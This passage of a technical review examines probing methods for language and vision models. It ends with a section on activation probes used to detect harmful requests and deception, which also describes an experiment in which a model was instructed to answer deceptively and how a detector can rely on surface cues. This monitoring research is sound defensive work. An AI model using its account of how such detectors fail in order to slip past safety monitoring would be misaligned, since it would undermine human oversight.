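| Only the MLP probe succeeds | Either result | The answer has a nonlinear code, or the probe computes it from other features |
| Both fail | Linear probe succeeds in a middle layer | The vector caused the model to compute or fetch the answer |
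| Both fail | Both fail until the last layers | The answer reaches the last token late, or the probes are too weak |

In the last case, probing the tokens of the input word as well would show whether the answer was already present there.

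## Image-text and time-series transformers: information lost, and information the probe computes

Two 2026 studies trained linear and MLP probes on the same activations and labels, a comparison missing from Nadaf's study. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, neither probe could reliably read spatial relations, and the researchers concluded that the relevant vector had lost this information. In a transformer that forecasts time series, MLP probes read properties such as variance almost perfectly before the network had computed them, so the probes were computing these properties themselves.

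### Spatial relations in CLIP

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The text network is a transformer, and it computes a caption's vector from the residual stream at the end-of-text token. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested whether this vector tracks a change to one concept in the caption.

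They built captions of up to five simple sentences, such as "A light is outside a shop", and replaced one colour or one spatial relation in each. They trained logistic regression on the original captions to predict the word due to change, then tested it on edited captions of other images. Their score is

EICS = Pr[f(h(x̃)) = ỹ] − 1/|C|

where x̃ is the edited caption, h(x̃) the vector at the end-of-text token, f the probe, ỹ the new label and |C| the number of classes. (EICS stands for Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability.)

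Guessing scores 0, and with 16 relations the maximum is 0.938. But most captions contain several relations and don't mark which one changed, so even a perfect reader would score lower. Garg and Shani therefore trained the same probe on each caption's word counts (a bag of words) as a reference.

At the last layer, averaged over five splits of the data, colours scored 0.312, close to the bag of words at 0.332. Relations scored 0.070, compared with 0.372 for the bag of words. To check for a nonlinear code, Garg and Shani repeated the test on one split using an MLP probe with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. The table gives the scores for relations.

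| Probe input | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.359 | 0.218 |
| Layer 0 | −0.001 | 0.020 |
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 0.066 | 0.086 |

Scores at layer 0 are about zero because the end-of-text token's initial embedding differs between captions only by position. At the last layer, the nonlinear gain is 0.020, or about five of the 242 test captions.

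### Lost or hidden

Garg and Shani conclude that the end-of-text vector has lost the relation rather than encoding it nonlinearly. Their evidence is the small gain from the MLP and the score of 0.930 that a linear probe reached on the relation word's own tokens. The relation is therefore readable where the word occurs, but little of it reaches the end-of-text vector. Averaging all token vectors didn't help much either, with a score of 0.093.

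The MLP's failure at the last layer is weaker evidence of lost information than it seems. The word counts certainly contain the relation word, yet the MLP scored 0.218 on them, well below logistic regression, so the shortfall must come from the probe's training. The MLP for CLIP's activations had about 166,000 parameters but trained on only about 960 captions, because early stopping reserved a fifth of the 1,196 for validation. Relative to each probe's own score on word counts, the last layer keeps 18% of the signal for the linear probe and 39% for the MLP.

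The MLP's fall from 0.214 at layer 2 to 0.086 at layer 12 is better evidence. At layer 2, the MLP did about as well as it did on the word counts, so a probe of this size can find the relation in CLIP's activations with this much data. The later layers made the relation harder to find, either by cancelling it or by adding other content that obscures it.

The size of the loss depends on the captions and labels. When each caption contained only the edited sentence, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the bag of words 0.938, so compressing five sentences into one vector accounts for part of the loss. When Garg and Shani merged near-synonyms such as "above" and "over", the linear probe's score on the original captions rose from 0.066 to 0.227, while the bag-of-words score rose only to 0.375. The vector seems to keep the rough meaning better than the exact word.

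The experiments support calling the relation "lost" only in the sense that these probes, trained on about a thousand captions, could extract little of it. The final vector very probably still determines the caption, because CLIP's text network reads from left to right, like the decoder-only models in the injectivity theorem.

Two other studies of CLIP indicate that a text vector can contain information that a decoder has trouble reconstructing. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained decoders to reconstruct captions from the single text vector. The decoders had trouble with relations between objects, which agrees with Garg and Shani. They also had trouble matching attributes to objects. Yet *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes can read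 these matches from CLIP's text vectors, though the two studies used different tests.

### Variance in a time-series transformer

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, asked which parts of forecasting models make properties of the data linearly readable. Their main model, PatchTST, cuts a time series into overlapping patches of 16 points and turns each into a token. One probing task was to predict which quartile a patch's variance fell into, so chance accuracy was 25%.

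On four datasets, they compared linear probes with MLP probes that had 128 hidden units. The table gives accuracy at the embedding (before the first layer) and the change in accuracy across the first layer's feed-forward block (the transformer's own MLP).

| Dataset | Linear: embedding | Linear: change | MLP: embedding | MLP: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 38.9% | +34.5 | 99.0% | −0.2 |
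| ETTh1 | 37.6% | +2.9 | 95.5% | −0.4 |
| Weather | 33.6% | +24.0 | 99.1% | −0.3 |
| Electricity | 41.6% | +30.5 | 97.5% | +0.2 |

Attention also raised the linear probes' scores on three of the datasets, but by less. The MLP probes again scored above 90% at the embedding for two other properties, the roughness of a patch and the spread of its frequencies.

The network has applied only one linear map and a shift by then, so it can't have computed the variance. For a patch x = (x₁, …, x₁₆), the embedding is

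h = Wx + p

where p depends on the token's position. The matrix W has full rank, so it loses nothing about the patch, and a probe that can separate p from the rest can recover x. The target is

Var(x) = (1/16) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the 16 points. The deviations from the average always add up to zero, so 15 independent weighted sums describe them completely. The variance can therefore be written directly in terms of the activations:

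Var(x) = (1/16) Σⱼ (aⱼᵀh + cⱼ)², for j = 1, …, 15

An MLP probe can learn the weights aⱼ and constants cⱼ and approximate each square with a few ReLU units. With 128 units, it has about eight per square, enough for a rough curve, and it only has to choose among four classes. The ETTh1 embedding has 16 numbers, so no linear step can fully separate the patch from its position, which may be why the MLP scores were lowest on that dataset.

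A linear probe can't compute a patch's variance because variance doesn't depend on sign. A patch that rises sharply and its mirror image that falls sharply have the same variance, but any weighted sum that goes up for one goes down for the other.

The MLP's success shows that the embedding preserves the patch, which the full rank of W already implied. The same probe should do about as well on the raw 16 numbers, or after a random projection of them. Kim and Kim's random-label control couldn't reveal the problem because they used the weak version, which assigns a new label to every token. They also split tokens from overlapping windows at random, which put nearly identical patches into the training and test sets and may have helped the MLP.

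The linear probes improved because the feed-forward block put the variance into a form that a weighted sum can recover, though the block added no information about the patch. Linear readability is the relevant measure here because PatchTST makes its forecasts with a linear map from the last layer. Whether the forecasts depend on variance is still unknown, because Kim and Kim's attempt to erase individual properties was inconclusive.

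### Running the same probe on the input

The two cases suggest training the same MLP on the raw input, or on the earliest layer that contains it, and comparing the scores.

| MLP on the input | MLP at the layer of interest | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The probe may be computing the fact itself |
| High | Low | The network made the fact harder to extract |
| Low | High | The network did work that the probe could not do alone |
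| Low | Low | The probe is too weak, or the input doesn't determine the fact |

PatchTST clearly fits the first row, and CLIP fits the second less clearly. Othello-GPT fits the third, because MLP probes read the board far better from the trained network than from an untrained one. A score on the input is limited by the decoder that produced it, as are the floors Garg estimated for Othello.

For CLIP, the word counts can also be used to check the probe. A researcher could adjust the MLP's width, regularisation and stopping rule until it matched logistic regression on the word counts, and only then interpret the MLP's score at the last layer.

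### Width, training data and learning curves

If a probe fails because it is too small, a larger one should do better on held-out data. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model solving logic puzzles. They trained four probes of different capacities to predict the model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. Training accuracy rose from 30.0% with the smallest probe to 95.9% with an MLP of 6.3 million parameters, but held-out accuracy stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, around the chance level of 17.6%. The larger probes only memorised more, so capacity was probably not the main obstacle, though all four had the same limited training data.

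A learning curve tests whether more data would help. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's validation loss against the number of training examples. If the loss is still falling at the largest training size, the experiment stopped too early. Garg and Shani's captions come from a collection of 108,077 images, so for common relations the curve could probably extend well beyond their 1,196 examples. A flat curve is stronger evidence that the information is absent, but it isn't proof, because a probe learning the product of twenty features would also show a flat curve until it had seen a very large number of examples.

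The number of training steps can also affect probe accuracy. On ETTm1, the linear probe's accuracy on variance after the feed-forward block rose from 70.2% at 1,000 steps to 85.4% at 80,000. At the embedding, it rose only from 38.6% to 38.7%, so longer training would not have helped there.

In a follow-up by Han and colleagues, one group of probes failed to train, finishing with training losses of 1.80 to 1.91, no better than the loss of about 1.79 from uniform guessing. The researchers did not compute accuracies for these probes, because a probe that fails to train provides no evidence about what the activations contain.

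Small test sets can also hide real differences between probes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) recommends calculating how often a comparison of two probes would detect a real difference, and aiming for at least 80%. If exactly one of the two CLIP probes is right on 15% of captions, detecting a true gain of 0.020 that often would take about 2,900 test captions, twelve times as many as Garg and Shani had. Their 242 captions are enough to show that the MLP's 0.086 is lower than its score at layer 2, which is well above the 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.13.

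### Planting a signal

A more direct check is to add a signal of known strength to the activations and see whether the probe finds it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recommends adding the signal in the real model rather than in a simulation. The probe then has to detect it among everything else in the activations.

Han and colleagues tested whether their probe could detect a planted signal at the tokens just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. Without the signal, the probe predicted the final answer with 22.1% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for chance. They then added the right candidate's embedding to the activations and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the embedding at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. The probe would probably have detected a signal of this kind unless it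 was very weak. But the probe works by comparing activations with the candidates' embeddings, so it was best suited to finding this kind of signal.

Testing for a nonlinear code requires planting a nonlinear signal. For a label y of +1 or −1, one way is

h′ = h + α(r·u + r·y·v)

where u and v are perpendicular directions, α is the strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random for each example. The planted term averages zero in both classes, so by the *LEACE* theorem it gives a linear probe nothing to use. An MLP can recover y by multiplying the signs along u and v, as in the example of the product ab. Increasing α from zero shows how strong the signal must be before the MLP finds it. For CLIP's 16 relations, four such signals with separate pairs of directions could encode the label. Garg and Shani describe no check of this kind.

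Planted signals can show that a negative result was uninformative. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, studied whether features of a vision model's internal routing help predict its errors. They first generated labels from the model's confidence alone, so that routing could add no information. MLP probes still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests, while linear probes showed none. The cause was early stopping, which selected the training checkpoint by accuracy although the study scored the probes on their predicted probabilities. Correcting this removed the false gains, but the corrected comparison missed a small planted signal in all 20 runs of both settings tested. Garg and Shani used the same software for their MLP, also with early stopping, but scored accuracy, so this mismatch doesn't affect them.

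The detection threshold can also be far above the strength of the signal researchers hope to find. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), detection became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one measured in the real data, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

### What a null result licenses

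A null result that passes these checks supports the conclusion that probes of this type and size, trained on this many examples, found no signal of the planted kind at this layer and token, but would have found one if it had been stronger than a certain threshold. The fact may still be present in a weaker form or a different code, and the result may not carry over to other models and tasks. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with a different probe, they could easily read the final answer at many points in its reasoning.

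A stronger conclusion is possible when researchers know how the rest of the network uses the activations. CLIP compares a caption with an image by normalising the final text vector, applying a linear map and measuring cosine similarity. If linear probes with enough data can't recover the spatial relation, this comparison can make little use of it, even if an MLP probe could recover it. Garg and Shani's results are consistent with this. CLIP matched the image to the original caption over an altered one in 62% of cases when they changed a colour, but in only 34% when they changed a spatial relation.

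## Interventions, and a task matched to untrained models

A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues reported that networks trained on language tasks encode properties those tasks don't require. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's activations and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match the property's importance to the model.

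Amnesic probing removes a property in steps. Researchers fit a linear probe, delete the direction it found, fit a new probe to what remains, and continue until no linear probe beats chance. Many studies take a shortcut and delete only the first direction:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If the model then performs worse, they conclude that it needed the property. If nothing changes, they conclude that it didn't.

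### Deleting one direction leaves the information behind

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether the shortcut removes anything, using small transformers and recurrent-style networks trained to track a running quantity, such as whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd number of ones (its parity). After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new linear probe on the edited activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original.

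Deleting the direction a probe reads can leave the property elsewhere in the activations, in which case the experiment doesn't test whether the model could do without it. Suppose the activations store a property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. The model fails if later layers read the first copy and works as before if they read the second, but the activations still contain y in both cases.

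Repeated removal gave a very different picture. On parity and a task about the order of shuffled items, deleting one direction cost the networks at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance. Repeated removal cost 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while deleting random subspaces of the same size cost at most 3.9%. (An appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% for a single direction on parity, apparently in two of the same networks, so the contrast may be smaller than the main text suggests.)

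Repeatedly removing directions can also do damage unrelated to the property. On a task about nested brackets, Jiang had to delete 100 of 128 directions, and deleting 100 random ones eliminated 31% to 64% of the networks' accuracy above chance.

One parity run had the opposite problem. After Jiang deleted 23 directions at the network's last layer, a new linear probe scored 51.4%, barely above chance, yet the network still solved the task. Only a normalisation and the output head follow that layer. If the head was linear, as output heads usually are, it recovered parity with a weighted sum that the new probe had failed to find.

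In these networks, MLP probes were at most 0.75 points more accurate than linear probes at the layers Jiang focused on, although the gain reached about 6 points at one earlier layer. But Jiang trained the MLP probes only on intact activations. An MLP probe might still have recovered the property after the linear removal, as one did from the celebrity photographs after erasure with LEACE.

### Features that matter to the probe but not to the model

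A probe's direction can affect the model even if most of the features contributing to it do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

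They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and deleting random features changed it for 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was much narrower, 12.2% against 8.5%.

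Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the answer, which partly determines the direction of this result. The probe ranking also does not account for how active each feature is, and deleting an inactive feature has no effect. When they took activity into account, deleting the features that contributed most to the probe's score changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as deleting the features best aligned with its weights. The experiment is therefore better evidence against interpreting a probe's weights directly than against the truth probe itself.

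### Interchange interventions, step by step

In an interchange intervention, researchers replace information with information from another input, rather than deleting it, and predict exactly how the answer should change. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to indirect object identification, a standard test for language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana".

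They proposed a simple algorithm for the task, in which A is the first name and B is the second. The algorithm determines whether the names occur in the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The Juana sentence has the pattern ABBA, so the answer is A.

To test whether a model works this way, they paired each sentence (the base) with another (the source) and proceeded as follows:

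1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations at one layer, h_b for the base and h_s for the source.
2. Convert both into new coordinates with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. By assumption, half of the coordinates represent the pattern.
3. Replace the base's pattern coordinates with the source's.
4. Convert the result back with the inverse of φ and let the model finish its computation.

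With P for the pattern coordinates and R for the rest, the edited activations are

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ_P(h_s), φ_R(h_b))

If the base is the Juana sentence and the source has the pattern ABAB, the algorithm predicts that the model will now answer "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

Researchers don't know the right map φ in advance, so they train it. They freeze the model and adjust φ by gradient descent until the edited model gives the algorithm's answers, then test φ on new pairs. The map is usually a rotation, which is linear. Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear but have an exact inverse.

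### A perfect score on an untrained model

With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights and 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. Nonlinear maps could also fit the algorithm to the two smaller ones after training, though less accurately than before.

The table summarises the results for the 410-million-parameter model. "New names" means the test sentences used names that never appeared in the map's training data.

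| Model | Names in the test | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Seen in training | Well below 100% | About 100% |
| Trained | Seen in training | Close to 100% | About 100% |
| Untrained | New | Failed | Failed |
| Trained | New | Fairly high | 100% |

An untrained model can score 100% under intervention and still be unable to do the task. Without a swap, the map φ and its inverse cancel, so the activations don't change and the model answers as poorly as usual. The correct answers appear only when the map combines activations from two sentences. The map has learned which activations make the frozen model produce each name, and it supplies them.

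The last two rows support this explanation. The map on the untrained model had apparently memorised how to produce particular names, which did not help with new names, whereas the map on the trained model could use the model's ability to find names in a sentence and copy them. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, even with a nonlinear map.

The linear map's accuracy also followed the model's own progress more closely during training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, while the most complex nonlinear map scored close to 100% at every step tested. This makes the linear result look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. In some cases the linear map also scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

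The nonlinear representation dilemma is that researchers who allow only linear alignment maps may miss information the model encodes nonlinearly, while those who allow any map can find almost any algorithm in almost any model. The same trade-off exists for probes. Interventions don't remove it, because a trained alignment map can do part of the computation, just as a trained probe can.

This dilemma came up in the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team added nonlinear steps to the standard linear method and raised average interchange accuracy for a city's continent from 75% to 83% on Llama-3.1-8B. A simpler variant without an MLP scored 84%, so the extra capacity didn't help there. The organisers warn that such methods may learn a variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more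 controls.

### Why a perfect map exists

The theorem behind the dilemma concerns any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. If five assumptions hold, some invertible map gives a perfect interchange accuracy, however the network really works. In plain words, the assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
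- At every layer, for each possible answer, some activations would make the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

A simplified version of the construction shows what each assumption contributes. Each input gets its own number, and φ maps the activations for input i to a vector with i in every coordinate. With two coordinates, input 3 becomes (3, 3) and input 8 becomes (8, 8). Because different inputs have different activations, each number identifies one input.

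Replacing the first coordinate of input 3 with that of input 8 gives (8, 3), which doesn't correspond to any ordinary input, so the inverse map can send it anywhere not already taken. The pair also identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. The inverse map can therefore send (8, 3) to activations that make the network give that answer, and such activations exist by the third assumption. When nothing is swapped, the network's answer is right by the fifth assumption.

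The map is in effect an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. They stress that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a map or that the map will work on new inputs. For example, in another experiment they tried to fit a small network to an implausible algorithm. A nonlinear map succeeded on over 99% of its training examples when there were only 1,000, but on no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million.

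The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models because they don't solve the task, so their perfect scores are an experimental finding. The finding is worrying because the maps were small enough to train and worked on new sentences, as long as the names had appeared in the maps' training data.

### Linear maps can join unrelated features

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out lookup tables of this kind but doesn't prevent false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can connect a direction that distinguishes the inputs with one that changes the output, even when the two are unrelated in the model.

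In their thought experiment, a model correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They then add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but give it no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear map can still make it look as though the subject's gender determines the verb.

Let g be the value of the useless neuron, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let n be the model's number signal, with "are" the answer when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so suppose that n is −0.5 for each. The map swaps the activations along a direction halfway between the two, u = (1, 1)/√2:

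h′ = h_b + u(u · (h_s − h_b))

| Base | Source | (g, n) before | (g, n) after | Verb after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | (−1, −0.5) | (0, +0.5) | are |
| Woman | Man | (+1, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) | is |

The two subjects differ only in g, but swapping along the diagonal moves half of that difference into n. The edits change the verb just as they would if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs, but it has no such rule.

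The same thing happened in a real language model, Pythia-1b. Sutter and colleagues trained a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates, and the edits made the model strongly favour plural verbs when the subject was a woman. Ordinary rotations also had some effect, but less consistently. The paper proves that such false matches exist for linear maps whenever the two directions separate the inputs and outputs cleanly enough, and for rotations under stricter conditions.

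A false match is harder to recognise when the feature is plausible. When adding 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and Llama-3.1-8B might do the same. If so, replacing its carry value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Arad and colleagues report that the standard rotation method produced the predicted answers at most 65% of the time at any layer. The slightly more flexible map did considerably better, which could look as if it had found a carry feature.

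Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map had instead linked two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes carries and one that changes the answer by ten. Deleting both directions lowered the model's addition accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Jiang's results make this weak evidence, because information about the carry may remain elsewhere in the activations. Stronger evidence is that the same method could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which are unrelated to carrying.

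They also propose a visual check, in which they place activations at many points in the plane found by the map and record how the model's output changes. For subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the two false features, all ordinary inputs lay in a neutral region, and the direction that separated these inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

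### Whether the next layer computes what the probe computes

Supporters of MLP probes can argue that a linear probe underestimates what is available to the model, because the model's next layer could compute whatever an MLP probe can. A transformer's MLP blocks have the same form as an MLP probe and are wider than most probes. Even the small Othello-GPT has 2,048 hidden units per block, twice as many as the probes in Nadaf's study of steering.

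A model can use nonlinearly encoded information. BlueDot's network did so when its next layer turned the hidden "country" feature back into a linear one. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) describes another case, in which a small transformer was trained to divide numbers modulo 97 with an MLP in place of its usual linear output. In some runs the model was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

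Saurez and colleagues use this experiment to argue that ordinary transformers favour linear codes. The output matrix and the step that copies information between tokens in attention are both linear. They prove that a feature read through such a linear step must lie in a fixed subspace, whatever the context. As a test, they used the activations for class names such as "France" to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Without training, and using the best attention head for each task, this method was 83% accurate for five countries in LLaMA3-8B, but only 52% for six emotions.

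The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests because it assumes that a linear step can read the feature. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover information the model uses to compute attention weights. It also doesn't cover information that only the MLP blocks read. The paper's experiment shows that a code need not be linear when an MLP reads it, and every transformer layer has an MLP. The architecture is therefore a reason to expect many linear codes, especially near the output, but not only linear ones.

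The main weakness of the next-layer argument is that "could" doesn't mean "does". A researcher trains the probe to find one fact, while the model's weights are already fixed and serve the model's own task. Suppose the stream contains the two features a and b from the first example, and each unit in the next block responds to only one of them. The block's output then has the form f(a) + g(b), and

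[f(+1) + g(+1)] + [f(−1) + g(−1)] = [f(+1) + g(−1)] + [f(−1) + g(+1)]

The product ab would give +2 on the left and −2 on the right. A block like this can't produce the product even with a million units, while an MLP probe can with two. Whether a block can produce it depends on which features its units combine, and that can't be determined from the block's width.

The argument is also too broad. The remaining layers together can compute far more than a single MLP probe, so by this argument almost anything that the prompt determines would count as available to the model, including the number of vowels in a sentence.

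### Checking what later layers read

Researchers can test directly whether later layers combine a and b. They edit the activations to produce each of the four combinations, keep everything else the same, and record some output F, such as the model's score for a particular word. The part of the output that depends on the product is

¼ [F(+1, +1) − F(+1, −1) − F(−1, +1) + F(−1, −1)]

This is zero if the two features affect the output only separately, and 1 if F equals ab. A value near zero for one word doesn't rule out an interaction that affects other words, so the output should be one that the model would use the product to compute. Any nonlinear step can mix features slightly, so the value should also be clearly larger than it is for pairs of features that aren't expected to interact.

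To test whether the next MLP block computes the product, researchers can edit only the block's copy of the stream, leaving the stream itself unchanged. The block computes the product if its output depends on it. Removing the part of the output that depends on the product then shows whether the model's answer depends on that part. The board edits in Othello-GPT couldn't, by themselves, show which form of a disc's colour later layers read.

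The edits must also apply to the same vector as the probe. Jiang points out that common software for running language models returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation, while edits to that layer are usually made before it. A probe and an edit nominally at the same layer may therefore act on different vectors.

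## Linear and nonlinear probes as detectors of harmful requests and deception

A company that uses a probe to flag dangerous requests needs the flags to be right, so the probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with the label, including information the model itself doesn't use. Probes are attractive for this because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the cost.

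The correlation may not hold on new data. Suppose a feature that tracks actual danger matches the training labels 90% of the time, while an incidental cue, such as an alarmed tone, matches them 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and the classes are equally common, logistic regression gives the cue a weight of ln 19 (2.94) and the feature a weight of ln 9 (2.20). The probe's output therefore matches the cue whenever the two differ, so the probe is 95% accurate on the training data. If tone is unrelated to danger among new users, accuracy falls to 50%, although the feature alone would still give 90%. A hidden layer wouldn't help, because these weights are already the best for the training data.

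*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe meant to flag conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency".

### Raising capacity one degree at a time

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed a detector whose capacity grows in steps. Its score is a polynomial in z, the average of the prompt's token vectors at one layer:

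P(z) = w₀ + wᵀz + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣᵀz)ᵏ, for k = 2, …, N and r = 1, …, R

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each term of higher degree k projects z onto R learned directions, raises the projections to the power k, and adds them with learned weights λ. Oldfield and colleagues used N = 5 and R = 64. On Gemma-3-27B, whose residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, each higher-degree term adds about 344,000 parameters. The degree-three term alone would need 155 billion parameters if it had a separate weight for every triple of coordinates.

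The product ab from the earlier example needs only two terms of degree two:

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

The product of three such features, abc, needs degree three. If all eight combinations are equally common, no polynomial of degree two achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, but four cubes give the product exactly:

abc = (1/24) [(a + b + c)³ − (a + b − c)³ − (a − b + c)³ − (−a + b + c)³]

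The researchers first fit the linear probe and freeze it, then train the degree-two terms to improve its score, freeze those, and do the same for each higher degree. The polynomial therefore still works as a detector when cut off after any degree, and the change in held-out score from one degree to the next is the gain from that degree. But a gain at degree three doesn't prove that triples of features matter, because (uᵀz)³ rises with uᵀz and can partly make up for a poorly fitted linear probe.

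The method also saves computation because the detector can stop at the linear score when it is clearly high or low, and evaluate the higher terms only for uncertain prompts. On Gemma, this often matched the full polynomial's performance while using little more computation on average than the linear probe.

### Harmful prompts, familiar and unfamiliar

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, with about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of which disguise a harmful request. The MLP probes had as many parameters as the polynomial probes, about 1.38 million on Gemma, while the linear probe had 5,377. All the probes took the same averaged vector as input, so pooling can't explain the differences between them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts flagged with the share of flags that are correct. The validation prompts are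 a random fifth of the training set.

| Model | Validation: linear | MLP | Polynomial | Test: linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

On Qwen, a 1.8-point gain on validation prompts disappeared on the test set. The gains on the other models are small, since half a point is about ten test prompts. Every probe scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on validation, a much larger difference than that between any two probes.

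It is unclear whether most of the benefit came from the higher degrees. A separate degree-two probe with a quarter of the parameters scored about as well as the full polynomial on Gemma's test prompts (88.8) and Llama's (84.8), but on Qwen it scored 84.9, below the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues also report that adding a degree sometimes lowered the score, and that scores levelled off as they raised the degree to ten.

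The choice of layer mattered almost as much as the form of the probe. At layer 40 of Gemma, the linear probe scored 86.9 and the MLP probe 88.2, but the linear probe reached 88.0 at layer 32. Comparing the probes only at layer 40 would have overstated the benefit of the MLP probe's hidden layer.

The nonlinear probes had a clearer advantage on datasets that other researchers had collected and labelled. The next table shows results for the layer-40 probes on ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to a chatbot, and on texts that OpenAI labelled for content moderation. The MLP here is a variant with an output after each layer.

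| Probe | ToxicChat: harmful caught | ToxicChat: false alarms | OpenAI: harmful caught | OpenAI: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78.7% | 12.5% | 85.4% | 32.6% |
| MLP | 82.8% | 10.1% | 89.7% | 34.5% |
| Polynomial | 82.2% | 8.0% | 90.0% | 32.0% |

On both datasets, the polynomial probe caught more harmful texts than the linear probe and raised fewer false alarms, so the improvement isn't just a shift in the threshold. The evidence comes from one layer of one model. Some of the false alarms also arise because the three datasets use different standards for what counts as harmful.

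Oldfield and colleagues also asked language models to judge the WildGuardMix test prompts from the text alone. The best, GPT-4o mini, scored 86.6, slightly below the layer-40 linear probe. The comparison favours the probes because they had learned WildGuardMix's labelling rules from its training set.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A detector needs one verdict for a prompt that may contain thousands of tokens. It can average the tokens' scores, take the highest one, read only the last token, or learn which tokens to count. The simplest attention probe does the last of these with two learned vectors, q and v:

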